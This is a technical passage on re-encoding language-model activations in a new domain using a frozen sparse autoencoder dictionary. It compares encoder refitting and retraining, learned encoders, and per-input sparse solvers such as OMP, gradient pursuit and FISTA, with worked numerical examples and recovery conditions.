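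Fitting the multipliers $s_i$ is a linear regression. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives one equation for each feature $i$:

$$\sum_j (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\langle z_i z_j\rangle\, s_j = \langle z_i\; d_i \cdot (x - b)\rangle,$$

where $d_i$ is the atom of feature $i$ and angle brackets denote an average over tokens. The products $d_i \cdot d_j$ account for overlap between atoms that fire together. With tens of thousands of features, gradient descent on the multipliers is easier than solving the equations directly. Features that fire on only a handful of tokens should keep a multiplier of 1, since there is too little data to estimate anything else.

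To keep the decoder frozen, the multipliers must be applied in the encoder. In a ReLU encoder, one can multiply the feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and its entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ by $s_i$. In a JumpReLU encoder, one must also multiply the feature's threshold by $s_i$. In a TopK encoder, the multipliers must be applied after selection, because rescaling the pre-activations would change which features are in the top $k$.

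### Refitting coefficients on the old support

One can go further and recompute the coefficients for each activation, trusting the old encoder only to say which atoms are active. If $W_S$ contains the columns for those atoms, least squares gives

$$z_S = (W_S^\top W_S)^{-1} W_S^\top (x - b).$$

With 50 active atoms, the refit requires solving a system of 50 equations per token. If some coefficients come out negative, non-negative least squares keeps them at zero or above. The refit can't have a higher error than the old code on the same activation, because the old coefficients were among the options.

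The refit is useful because atoms overlap. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ have length 1 and $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.6$, and the activation (after removing $b$) is $2d_1 + d_2$. An encoder that projects onto each atom gives coefficients of 2.6 and 2.2, because each coefficient includes part of the other atom. The squared error is 2.66, compared with a squared length of 7.4 for the activation. Least squares returns 2 and 1 with no error. A trained encoder does better than plain projection, but it must use the same correction for overlap on every input.

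The refit also helps diagnose the amortisation gap. The drop from the old encoder's error to the refitted error is the error caused by poor coefficients, and any further drop to the solver's error is the error caused by a poor choice of atoms. If the first drop accounts for most of the gap, there may be no need to train anything.

The diagnosis assumes that the support is sparse. In synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs switched on about 90% of all features, and only about one in ten of those was truly active. Least squares on a support that large can fit almost anything without finding the right features.

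### Training a new encoder against the old decoder

When the old encoder picks the wrong atoms, the next step is to train its parameters on the new domain while holding the decoder fixed:

$$\min_{W_{\text{enc}},\, b_{\text{enc}},\, \theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\|x - b - W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(f(x))\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $\theta$ its thresholds if it has any, and $\Omega$ a sparsity penalty, such as the sum of the coefficients or the number of active atoms.

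The gradients pass through the decoder without changing it. If $r = x - \hat{x}$ is the residual, a training step moves the encoder row of an active feature $i$ in proportion to $(d_i \cdot r)(x - b)$. When the reconstruction has too little of atom $i$, the feature's coefficient rises on similar inputs. An inactive feature gets no such update.

Ordinary SAE training code can change a frozen decoder by accident. Many scripts rescale the atoms to length 1 after each step or replace atoms that have stopped firing, and weight decay can shrink the decoder matrix even when it gets no gradient. All of these need to be turned off. If the code stores a single $b$ for both the encoder and the decoder, the encoder needs its own copy.

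The old encoder is the natural starting point for retraining because it has already learned to compensate for overlaps between atoms. The alternative is the transpose of the decoder, $W_{\text{dec}}^\top$, which projects the activation onto each atom. The transpose carries over nothing from the old domain's statistics, but each projection includes contributions from all overlapping atoms, and the thresholds must be set again.

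Some indirect evidence suggests that the transpose isn't a bad starting point. Tao and colleagues studied driving world models, which are networks that predict traffic scenes and choose a vehicle's actions. They used a relative of the SAE in which each unit is a block of four directions instead of a single atom. Tying the encoder to the decoder throughout training gave slightly better reconstruction than learning it separately (68.4% of variance explained instead of 67.0%), but slightly worse agreement with labelled road scenes. The experiment did not involve a new domain or a frozen decoder. A short training run from each starting point would show which works better for a given SAE.

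**Controlling L0.** Unless something limits L0, training will reduce error by using more atoms. In Wright and Sharkey's experiments, every variant that adjusted the encoder without a sparsity penalty used far more atoms than the original SAE. TopK avoids this by fixing the number of active atoms. BatchTopK requires refitting the thresholds on new-domain training data afterwards, while ReLU and JumpReLU require tuning $\lambda$ until L0 matches the target. An L1 penalty brings shrinkage back, so refitting the multipliers should be the last step. It also helps to set a tolerance for L0 in advance. For SAEs whose L0 could vary, Tao and colleagues required the average number of active features to be within 10% of a target of 64.

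Retraining the encoder on new-domain data can make it less accurate on general text, even though the decoder's atoms stay fixed. Mixing general text into the training data is meant to prevent this. It matters when one encoder has to serve both domains, as in a fair comparison of feature frequencies.

Full fine-tuning on other real domains also caused forgetting, as it had with the United Nations debates. After Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned their SAE on chemistry, its unexplained variance on general text almost doubled, to 0.552, and its L0 on that text reached 95. After fine-tuning on Russian, the figures were 0.483 and 66. They also tried different mixtures of general and domain text, but none balanced performance on the two as well as keeping the old SAE unchanged and adding a small second one. Freezing the decoder should reduce the forgetting, but by an unknown amount. An even mixture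 is a reasonable first attempt, followed by one or two others, with the error on each domain reported separately.

Some features never fire on the new domain because they are irrelevant to it, such as a baseball feature on chemistry papers, and this is harmless. It is a problem when the encoder never activates a feature that the new domain needs, because that feature's encoder weights then get no gradient from the reconstruction error. Running a solver on held-out activations can distinguish the two cases. If the solver often uses a feature that the encoder never activates, the problem is in the encoder.

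The usual way to revive dead features is to reset their atoms to random directions, which O'Neill and colleagues did every 15,000 steps when they trained SAEs on GPT-2. This would destroy part of a frozen dictionary. One can instead reset only a dead feature's encoder row, pointing it along the existing atom, and lower the feature's threshold until it fires on a small share of tokens.

Freezing the decoder needn't cause many dead features. When Korznikov and colleagues trained encoders with frozen random decoders on general text, 0.5% of the features were dead, compared with 0.1% in fully trained SAEs. They counted a feature as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in a million, so a sample of 100,000 tokens would be far too small to apply this test.

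Training should stop when the error on held-out documents, measured at the target L0, stops falling. Tao and colleagues were more cautious with some of their models, stopping only after at least five passes through the data, six checks in a row without a relative improvement of 0.01%, and two reductions of the learning rate.

If the encoder will also handle general text, deciding when to stop training requires measuring error on general text as well as on the new domain. Koriagin and colleagues found that their small second SAE could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31% when trained on fewer than 100 million tokens. Beyond 200 million tokens, the reduction was under 1%. Their method adds new atoms, so these thresholds won't transfer directly, but tracking only one domain carries the same risk.

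An encoder that starts from trained weights needs a lower learning rate than one that starts from scratch. Korznikov and colleagues used $2 \times 10^{-4}$ from scratch, while Tao and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-5}$ when they adjusted only the encoder side of their trained models. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) used a constant $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for a short fine-tune at the end of ordinary SAE training. It also added a second loss term, which penalises differences between the language model's predictions with and without the SAE. One could add the same term to encoder-only training if fidelity to the model's predictions matters more than squared error.

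If the trained encoder still leaves a large error, one compromise is to let the atoms move a little. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with random atoms on general text, requiring each atom to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This closed more than three-quarters of the gap in explained variance between fully frozen random atoms and a normal SAE. However, a cosine of 0.8 allows a rotation of up to 37 degrees, which is large for an atom that is meant to keep its old label.

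### What a linear encoder cannot do

Training cannot remove a limit that O'Neill and colleagues proved for encoders of the usual form. For a dictionary of $n$ atoms in $d < n$ dimensions, no such encoder can recover every code with at most $K$ non-zero entries, where $K$ is at least 2, even if each code could in principle be worked out from its activation.

The proof rests on the rank of the pre-activations. Leave out the biases and let

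$$P = W_{\text{enc}} W_{\text{dec}},$$

an $n \times n$ matrix. Its entry $P_{ij}$ is the pre-activation of feature $i$ when atom $j$ alone is present with strength 1. Since every activation has only $d$ dimensions, the rank of $P$ is at most $d$.

Now suppose a ReLU encoder recovers every code. When atom $j$ is present alone, its pre-activation must be 1, so $P_{jj} = 1$, and the others must be zero or negative. When atoms $i$ and $j$ are present together, the pre-activations add up, and feature $i$ receives $P_{ii} + P_{ij} = 1 + P_{ij}$. The correct coefficient is 1, so $P_{ij}$ must be zero. This holds for every pair, so $P$ is the identity matrix, which has rank $n$. But the rank of $P$ can't exceed $d$, so no such encoder exists.

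According to O'Neill and colleagues, the result also holds for encoders with biases. With small changes, the argument covers JumpReLU and TopK, because both leave the values they keep unchanged. For the GPT-2 SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained, which had 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions, $P$ would need 22 times the rank it can have.

The theorem covers all sparse codes, but a single domain uses only some of them. If atoms $i$ and $j$ never occur together, $P_{ij}$ can be any negative number instead of having to be zero. If the domain uses at most $d$ atoms and they are linearly independent, the pseudo-inverse of their decoder columns recovers every code exactly, and the encoder can switch all the other features off. Real domains probably use more atoms than that, but the example shows why an encoder fitted to medical text could do better on it than one fitted to the whole web.

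O'Neill and colleagues note that some earlier theorems seem to contradict theirs. Those theorems assume that codes come from a particular distribution, and they require success on most codes rather than all of them. Retraining on a new domain likewise aims for success on most codes from that domain.

The new encoder has the drawback of being specialised to its own training data. In the synthetic shift studied by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, SAEs still failed on withheld feature combinations when given more training data. An encoder trained on cardiology notes may similarly fail on oncology notes, so the training sample should cover the whole domain of interest.

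### Stronger encoders for the same decoder

The theorem applies only to encoders with a single linear map, and the decoder will accept a code from any source. The simplest upgrade is a multilayer perceptron, which adds a hidden layer:

$$f(x) = s\big(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x)\big).$$

If the encoder is a multilayer perceptron, its final pre-activations aren't a linear function of the activation, so the rank argument no longer applies. O'Neill and colleagues trained such an encoder, with 8,448 hidden units, on GPT-2 activations from general web text. It had a normalised squared error of 0.055 with 31 active atoms, while the standard encoder had 0.061 with 36. Its features also scored higher on an automated test of interpretability, but 22% of them were dead, compared with 11% for the standard encoder. They trained each encoder together with its own decoder, so the comparison doesn't show how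 much a perceptron would help when the decoder is frozen.

A second option copies the structure of a solver. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) improves a code in repeated steps. Each step computes the residual, projects it onto the atoms, adds a fraction of the result to the code and sets small coefficients to zero. Learned ISTA, or LISTA, turns a fixed number of these steps into the layers of a network. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues set it out, layer $t$ computes

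$$z^{(t+1)} = S_{\theta_t}\big(W_t\,z^{(t)} + B_t\,x\big),$$

where $S_{\theta_t}$ shrinks coefficients towards zero by a threshold. ISTA derives $W_t$ and $B_t$ from the dictionary, whereas LISTA learns them separately for each layer. They cite the original LISTA work as matching the quality of more than 100 iterations of a fast version of ISTA with 10 to 20 layers.

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that a standard SAE with non-negative codes is a one-layer LISTA, trained to reconstruct its input sparsely instead of to predict known codes. Adding layers could let the encoder correct its first estimate. In the earlier three-atom example, the encoder wrongly activates atom 3 because the input resembles it. A second layer could reduce that atom's activation to correct the resulting overshoot in the reconstruction.

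Size is a practical obstacle. $W_t$ has $n^2$ entries, which for 65,536 atoms is 4.3 billion per layer. The frozen decoder offers a way round this, since each layer can use it to compute the residual:

$$z^{(t+1)} = S_{\theta_t}\big(z^{(t)} + B_t\,(x - b - W_{\text{dec}}\,z^{(t)})\big).$$

Only $B_t$ and the thresholds need training. For activations with 2,304 dimensions, $B_t$ has about 151 million entries, as many as an ordinary encoder matrix.

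Even one correction can help substantially. The driving-model method of Tao and colleagues computes an initial estimate, projects the residual back onto its blocks, and selects again. In their ablation, this version explained 67.0% of the variance, compared with 59.7% for a version trained without the correction. However, the domain did not change, and the decoders were trained along with the encoders.

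In their larger training runs, the first guess became useless by itself because the loss covered only the final output. Its error was about twice the variance of the activations, although the corrected reconstruction explained 76% of that variance. Adding a loss on the first guess would help anyone who wants to read the intermediate codes or skip the later layers to save time. When Tao and colleagues did this while training only the encoder side, the first guess's error fell by 30%.

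### Training an encoder to imitate a solver

An encoder can be trained to predict a solver's codes rather than to minimise reconstruction error. One runs the solver on a sample of new-domain activations, stores the codes $z^*$, and trains the encoder with a loss such as $\|f(x) - z^*\|^2$. The original LISTA used this kind of supervised training. One advantage over training on reconstruction error is that a silent feature gets a training signal whenever the solver uses it.

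The main risk comes from atoms that are nearly interchangeable. If the solver picks atom 5 on some tokens and the very similar atom 9 on others, an encoder that can't distinguish the cases will predict half of each, which is less sparse than either solution. One remedy is to train the encoder only to predict which atoms the solver used, keep the $k$ most likely, and compute their coefficients by least squares. Another is to train the encoder to match the solver's reconstruction instead of its code. In one of their recipes, Tao and colleagues similarly trained the model's first guess to match the final reconstruction from a frozen copy of the model.

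A weak encoder limits the results even when its training targets are good. O'Neill and colleagues trained encoders directly on the true codes of synthetic data, which are better targets than any solver could supply. They scored each encoder by matching each learned feature to a true one and averaging the correlations. A perceptron with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. The difference was slightly larger in a bigger test with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, in 200 dimensions. It therefore makes sense to use a perceptron or LISTA from the start when training an encoder to imitate a solver.

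### The known-dictionary experiment

The closest controlled test of encoder-only training is the small synthetic comparison by O'Neill and colleagues, with 16 features in 8 dimensions. They gave every method the true dictionary, trained the encoders on reconstruction error alone, and used the true codes only for scoring.

The perceptron's lead of nearly 10% over the standard encoder was about the same with 32 hidden units as with 256, so one modest hidden layer was enough for a problem this small. Individual optimisation starting from the standard encoder's output ranked first. The ranking was similar when some features were much more common than others, although the optimisation was less stable and got worse for a while before recovering.

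This supports the idea that a better encoder can get more out of a fixed dictionary. But the dictionary was exactly right and the data did not shift, so the test leaves out the main difficulty of a new domain, that some atoms may be wrong or missing. The optimiser was also basic, and O'Neill and colleagues note that a more advanced algorithm might have done even better. The optimiser succeeded when it started from the encoder's output, which suggests that a retrained encoder could give a per-input solver a good first guess even when the encoder's own codes are not accurate enough.

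## Solving for the code of each activation

A per-input solver uses only the frozen decoder and the activation. It has no weights fitted to the old domain, so its answer does not depend on how strong the features were there or which ones occurred together. However, it must run a new search for every token. A dictionary of 65,536 atoms contains more than two billion pairs and far too many sets of 50 to try, so practical solvers approximate. Greedy solvers add atoms one at a time, while joint solvers adjust all the coefficients together, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero.

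A dictionary of two atoms in three dimensions is enough to show how they differ:

$$a_1 = (1, 0, 0), \qquad a_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0).$$

Subtracting the decoder's bias $b$ from the activation gives $x = a_1 + 2a_2 = (2.2, 1.6, 0)$, so the correct code is (1, 2). A one-pass encoder that uses the atoms as its rows returns the inner product of $x$ with each atom, giving coefficients of 2.2 and 2.6. With these coefficients, the reconstruction of $x$ is (3.76, 2.08, 0), and the squared error is 36% of the squared length of $x$. Both coefficients are too large because the atoms overlap ($a_1 \cdot a_2 = 0.6$).

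### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit starts from a code of zeros, with the whole activation as the residual $r$. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, set it out as a loop:

1. Compute the inner product of every atom with $r$.
2. Choose the atom whose inner product is largest in absolute value.
3. Add that inner product to the atom's coefficient.
4. Subtract the same multiple of the atom from $r$, and repeat.

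In the example, the larger inner product is 2.6, so the first step gives $a_2$ a coefficient of 2.6 and leaves a residual of (0.64, −0.48, 0). The inner products are now 0.64 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, so the second step gives $a_1$ a coefficient of 0.64. The code is now (0.64, 2.6), and the error has fallen to 3.1%.

Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the chosen inner product, here by 6.76 and then by 0.41. It also leaves the residual perpendicular to the atom just chosen, but not to those chosen earlier. The remaining 3.1% error arises because the first step set the coefficient of $a_2$ as if $a_1$ were absent, and the second step did not revise it. A third step would choose $a_2$ again, with an inner product of −0.384, and lower its coefficient to 2.216. The error would then be 1.1%, and each further step would cut it by another 64%.

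SAE codes are non-negative, which makes this correction harder. The obvious non-negative version of matching pursuit chooses the largest positive inner product at each step. After two steps the inner products are 0 and −0.384, so none is positive and the algorithm stops at 3.1%.

The atoms need to have length 1, or the method will tend to select long atoms over well-aligned ones. Some SAE training recipes only keep the atoms' lengths at or below 1. For these SAEs, one can run the solver on a copy of the dictionary with every atom rescaled to length 1, then divide each coefficient by its atom's original length.

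### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) chooses atoms in the same way, but after each choice it recomputes all the coefficients by least squares on the atoms chosen so far, which is the support refit from the previous section. In the example, the first step again gives $a_2$ a coefficient of 2.6. The second step adds $a_1$, and the refit changes the code to (1, 2), which reconstructs the activation exactly.

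Refitting at every step is better than refitting once at the end because it affects which atoms are chosen next. After a refit, the residual is perpendicular to every chosen atom, so the next inner products depend only on the part of the activation that those atoms cannot reconstruct. OMP therefore never chooses the same atom twice. If the code must be non-negative, the refit can use non-negative least squares instead of ordinary least squares. An atom whose coefficient falls to zero then drops out of the support and makes room for another.

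### Gradient pursuit

Exact least squares relies on matrix decompositions, which run poorly on the accelerators that hold the language model. Blumensath and Davies proposed gradient pursuit, an approximation that needs only matrix multiplications. It replaces each least-squares refit with a single step in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

Let $S$ be the set of chosen atoms, including the new one, and let $D_S$ hold those atoms as columns. The direction is $g_S = D_S^\top r$, which the method has already computed, since these are the inner products it used to choose an atom. Moving the coefficients by $\alpha g_S$ changes the reconstruction by $\alpha c$, where $c = D_S\, g_S$. The new squared error is

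$$\|r - \alpha c\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\alpha\, r \cdot c + \alpha^2 \|c\|^2,$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives the best step size:

$$\alpha = \frac{r \cdot c}{\|c\|^2}.$$

Google DeepMind's version changes two lines to keep the code non-negative. It drops the absolute value when choosing an atom, and it sets any negative coefficients to zero after each step.

With only two atoms, gradient pursuit takes the same first two steps as matching pursuit and also arrives at (0.64, 2.6). Unlike non-negative matching pursuit, gradient pursuit updates every chosen atom, including those with negative inner products, so its third step lowers the coefficient of $a_2$ to 2.216 and it continues towards (1, 2). A variant that also uses the previous direction, which Blumensath and Davies call approximate conjugate gradient pursuit, reaches (1, 2) exactly on the second step.

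The gradient methods have a clearer advantage over matching pursuit on larger problems. Blumensath and Davies generated 1,000 random dictionaries of 256 atoms in 128 dimensions. With 64 atoms active, both gradient methods came close to OMP's error, while matching pursuit had a much larger error. With 12 active, every method eventually found the right atoms, but OMP took 12 steps, the gradient methods slightly more, and matching pursuit nearly 100.

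In a further test, matching pursuit identified all the active atoms in 90% of runs only when there were fewer than 20, while the conjugate variant did so with up to 28. Random atoms overlap less systematically than learned ones, so these figures are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how well they would perform on an SAE.

Gradient pursuit may select the same atom more than once, which amounts to an extra correction step, so $k$ steps can produce fewer than $k$ atoms. Forbidding repeats made exact recovery worse in the same tests. Lewis Smith, who ran the DeepMind experiments, found repeats rare in practice, but a careful implementation should count distinct atoms rather than steps.

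### Joint optimisation: ISTA and FISTA

A greedy method commits to one atom before it has considered the next. The alternative is to let all the atoms compete from the start, by minimising

$$\tfrac12\,\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \quad \text{subject to } z \ge 0,$$

where $D$ is the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. The L1 penalty takes the place of a limit on the number of atoms. This makes the problem convex, so an algorithm cannot get trapped in a poor local minimum.

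ISTA, on which the learned encoder LISTA is based, repeats one update:

$$z \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; z + \eta\, D^\top (x - Dz) - \eta\lambda\big).$$

The term $\eta\lambda$ is the threshold that removes small coefficients. The step size $\eta$ can be $1/L$, where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. $L$ is easy to compute because the much smaller matrix $DD^\top$ has the same largest eigenvalue, and a frozen dictionary requires computing it only once.

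For the two example atoms, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so $\eta = 0.625$. With $\lambda = 0.16$, each update subtracts $\eta\lambda = 0.1$. Starting from zero, ISTA gives (1.275, 1.525), then (1.181, 1.619), then (1.111, 1.689), and it converges to (0.9, 1.9). After the first update, each step removes a quarter of the remaining distance, which is the ratio of the smaller eigenvalue to the larger, 0.4/1.6. This fraction shrinks as atoms overlap more, falling to 2% for two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.96.

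FISTA, a faster version by Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, adds momentum. It applies the ISTA update to a point $y$ that lies a little further along the direction of the last move:

$$y_{m+1} = z_m + \frac{t_m - 1}{t_{m+1}}\,(z_m - z_{m-1}), \qquad t_{m+1} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4t_m^2}}{2},$$

with $t_1 = 1$ and $y_1 = z_0$. The momentum factor is zero at first and approaches 1. In the example, the first two steps are the same as ISTA's. After six steps, each coefficient is within 0.015 of its final value, while ISTA's are still 0.089 away. FISTA then overshoots slightly before settling, so its objective can rise briefly without anything having gone wrong.

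Beck and Teboulle prove how fast each method closes in on the minimum. If $F$ is the objective, $z^*$ a minimiser and $z_0$ the starting code, then after $m$ steps

$$F(z_m) - F(z^*) \le \frac{L\,\|z_0 - z^*\|^2}{2m} \ \text{ for ISTA}, \qquad \frac{2L\,\|z_0 - z^*\|^2}{(m+1)^2} \ \text{ for FISTA}.$$

Making the bound 100 times smaller takes 100 times as many steps with ISTA but only about 10 times as many with FISTA. When the FISTA paper tested both on sharpening a blurred photograph, ISTA had a higher objective after 1,000 steps than FISTA had after 100. The paper's objective omits the factor of ½, so its $L$ is twice as large, and its $\lambda$ must be doubled to give the same code. Mixing the two conventions can easily give the wrong L0.

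Starting from the encoder's code (2.2, 2.6) instead of zero halves the squared distance to (0.9, 1.9), which also halves both bounds. Because the problem is convex, the starting point affects how quickly the solver converges but not which code it reaches, unless several codes tie for the minimum. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried both kinds of starting point in their synthetic-shift experiment, and neither could make up for wrong atoms.

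### Choosing the penalty

The L1 penalty shrinks coefficients here just as it does in SAE training, which is why the example converges to (0.9, 1.9) instead of (1, 2). At $\lambda = 0.16$ this adds an error of only 0.4%, but the problem grows as the code gets sparser. While both atoms are active, the solution is

$$z = (1 - 0.625\lambda,\; 2 - 0.625\lambda).$$

So $a_1$ drops out only when $\lambda$ reaches 1.6. By then the coefficient of $a_2$ has fallen to 1 and the error is 43%. The best code using $a_2$ alone has a coefficient of 2.6 and an error of 8.6%. The L1 solution should therefore determine only which atoms to use, and non-negative least squares should then set their coefficients.

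Using the same $\lambda$ for every token gives more atoms to activations with larger norms. In the example, doubling $x$ has the same effect on the support as halving $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda$ for each token to a fixed fraction of the largest inner product between an atom and the activation avoids this. At a fraction of 1 the code is all zeros (in the example, when $\lambda = 2.6$), so the useful fractions lie between 0 and 1.

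### When to stop and how to match the old L0

Greedy methods can match the old L0 on every token by stopping at the right number of atoms. One run also gives the results for every smaller number of atoms along the way, so plotting the error against L0 takes little extra compute. This plot is more informative than a single comparison.

An L1 penalty controls the number of active atoms only indirectly, so the penalty is usually tuned by bisection. One runs FISTA on a sample of tokens, raises the penalty if the average L0 is too high, lowers it if it is too low, and repeats. If the counts must match on every token, one can choose a slightly smaller penalty, keep the $k$ largest coefficients and refit them.

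FISTA also needs a stopping rule. A reasonable one is to stop when the support has stayed the same for several steps and the objective is barely changing. Stopping too early leaves small coefficients that further steps would have set to zero, which inflates L0 and makes the solver look worse than it is.

Another option is to stop when the solver's error on a token falls to the old encoder's error, then compare how many atoms the solver and the encoder used. This is useful when the new domain may have more features per token than the old one, because no fixed $k$ is then obviously right.

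*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 image activations often became unstable when $k$ was much larger at inference than in training. Those SAEs used their own encoders. With OMP, an extra atom can never increase the error, because the refit can set its coefficient to zero, but this doesn't show that the extra atoms are meaningful.

### The error that no solver can remove

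If we add 1.5 along the third axis, the activation becomes (2.2, 1.6, 1.5). OMP still finds the code (1, 2), but leaves a squared error of 2.25, which is 23.3% of the activation's squared length of 9.65. No solver can get a lower error, however many steps it takes, because neither atom has a component along the third axis.

If the 1.5 error appears on every token, the likely cause is the decoder's bias $b$, and re-estimating $b$ removes the error. If the error appears only on some tokens, the dictionary is missing an atom.

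Real SAE dictionaries rarely fail this completely, since they normally span the whole space. They still have a minimum error because each code can use only a limited number of atoms and its coefficients must be non-negative. If we add a third atom, (0, 0, 1), to the example, the lowest possible error is 30% when the code can use one atom, 6.6% with two and zero with three.

When a concept in a new domain has no atom of its own, the solver can usually still build it from several loosely related atoms. This leaves fewer atoms for other features, because the solver may use only a limited number. If the solver needs three times as many atoms to bring the error on medical text down to its usual level, the dictionary probably lacks dedicated atoms for medical concepts, even though it can reconstruct them.

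### When the sparse code is unique

A low error does not guarantee that the solver has found the right atoms. Return to the original activation, (2.2, 1.6, 0), and add the atom $a_3 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ to $a_1$ and $a_2$. Its inner product with the activation is 2.72, which is larger than the 2.6 for $a_2$, so OMP chooses $a_3$ first. It then adds $a_1$ and arrives at

$$x = 0.067\,a_1 + 2.667\,a_3.$$

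The wrong code and the true code, $a_1 + 2a_2$, both use two atoms and have zero error. An L1 penalty also favors the wrong code, because the wrong code's coefficients sum to 2.73 and the true code's sum to 3.

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, give a condition that excludes such ties. For each number $s$, they define the restricted isometry constant $\delta_s$ as the smallest value for which

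$$(1 - \delta_s)\,\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1 + \delta_s)\,\|z\|^2$$

holds for every code $z$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. A small $\delta_s$ means that any $s$ atoms are close to perpendicular. If $\delta_{2k} < 1$, no combination of $2k$ or fewer atoms can cancel to zero, which is the uniqueness condition mentioned earlier. It is sufficient because two codes with $k$ atoms each differ in at most $2k$ entries, and if both gave the same activation, their difference would be such a combination.

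For the three atoms in the example, $\delta_2$ is 0.96, so codes with a single atom are unique. But all three atoms lie in one plane, so a combination of them cancels to zero, and the condition fails for codes with two atoms.

A unique code may still be hard to find. Blumensath and Davies quote a theorem that gives a sufficient condition for a pursuit method to choose only correct atoms. Each atom outside the true code is written as nearly as possible as a combination of the atoms in it, and the condition holds if the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most 1 for every such atom. Here $a_3 = 0.35\,a_1 + 0.75\,a_2$, so the sum is 1.1 and the condition fails. The same sum determines whether an L1 penalty with positive coefficients favors the wrong atom. Replacing $0.35\,a_1 + 0.75\,a_2$ with one unit of $a_3$ lowers the penalty by 0.1.

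Conditions like these are sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary. Candes and Tao's guarantee for L1 minimisation covers random dictionaries with twice as many atoms as dimensions if at most 0.023% of the atoms are active. For 8,192 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, that allows only one active atom. In their experiments with the same ratio, exact recovery worked until about 17% of the atoms were active, which would be roughly 1,400 atoms here.

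Computing $\delta_{2k}$ for a trained SAE is intractable, and the guarantees assume that an activation is exactly a sum of $k$ atoms, which is not true of real activations. The theory therefore cannot guarantee that a solver picked the right atoms, though it can explain why a solver picked the wrong ones.

### Near-duplicate atoms

Even when a code is unique, a tiny change in the activation can alter it completely. The atoms $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $a_3 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Suppose the solver may use only one of them, and the activation is (1.4, 1.4, 0), midway between them in direction. Adding 0.01 to the first entry and subtracting it from the second makes the solver choose $a_3$, and the opposite change makes it choose $a_2$. The reconstruction error is almost the same either way, but a different feature appears to be present.

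Allowing both atoms does not solve the problem. When two atoms of length 1 have cosine similarity $\rho$, the smaller eigenvalue of their matrix of inner products is $1 - \rho$. Noise of size $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the least-squares coefficients by $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The change is $1.6\,\epsilon$ for $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $5\,\epsilon$ for $a_2$ and $a_3$.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse the same instability for L1 codes. Their bound on how sharply a code responds to a change in the activation grows as the smallest eigenvalue for the active atoms approaches zero and as the overlap between active and inactive atoms increases. They argue that the overcomplete dictionaries of language-model SAEs necessarily violate the classical condition for L1 methods to find the right support.

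The elastic net penalty used to stabilise SAE training also works in a solver with a frozen dictionary. It adds $\lambda_2 \sum_i z_i^2$ to the objective, so the result of each ISTA update is divided by $1 + 2\eta\lambda_2$. The smallest eigenvalue rises by $2\lambda_2$. For $a_2$ and $a_3$, setting $\lambda_2 = 0.02$ doubles it from 0.04 to 0.08 and halves the sensitivity to noise. The penalty also increases shrinkage and tends to make the solver split a feature between similar atoms instead of choosing one, which raises L0.

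How often this matters depends on the dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that the inner products between atoms of standard SAEs trained on vision models were sharply concentrated around zero. Most pairs should therefore cause no trouble. But each atom may still have a few close neighbours that compete with it, and these would barely show in a histogram over all pairs.

To check whether the choice of atoms is stable, one can add a little noise to the new-domain activations, run the solver again and count how many atoms change. If many do, one can group atoms with a cosine similarity above a threshold such as 0.9 and add up their coefficients before comparing feature frequencies between domains. OMP and gradient pursuit also rarely select both atoms of a close pair, because once one is in the code, little of the residual points towards the other. If a general atom for drugs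 and a similar one for antibiotics both belong in the code, these greedy solvers may select only one of them.

### Gradient pursuit on trained dictionaries

Smith's DeepMind experiments from the first section are the main test of gradient pursuit on SAEs. On text from the training distribution, gradient pursuit generally recovered significantly more loss than the original encoders at the same L0. Results were similar in larger models and at other places in the network.

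The comparison put gradient pursuit at a disadvantage because it used a single dictionary across the whole range of sparsities, whereas each point on the encoders' curve came from a separate SAE trained for that sparsity. However, measuring sparsity by L0 favoured gradient pursuit. SAE encoders produce many tiny coefficients that count towards L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction, while gradient pursuit tends to give any atom it selects a substantial coefficient.

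The tiny coefficients explain only part of the gain. When the team kept only the encoder's largest $k$ coefficients and refitted them, gradient pursuit still did consistently better, so it must have chosen better atoms for reconstruction as well as better coefficients.

Shrinkage does not explain the gain either. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), also from DeepMind, compared the solver with a standard SAE with a learned rescaling and shift to correct for shrinkage, and the solver still did better. Its advantage was smaller over gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. A solver may therefore help less when the old encoder is already good.

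The advantage of the dictionary trained at an L0 of 99 does not seem to depend on the solver. When Smith used the original encoders and kept only their largest coefficients, SAEs with a high L0 again looked better. This is a reason to try a public SAE with a fairly high L0 first when re-encoding a new domain.

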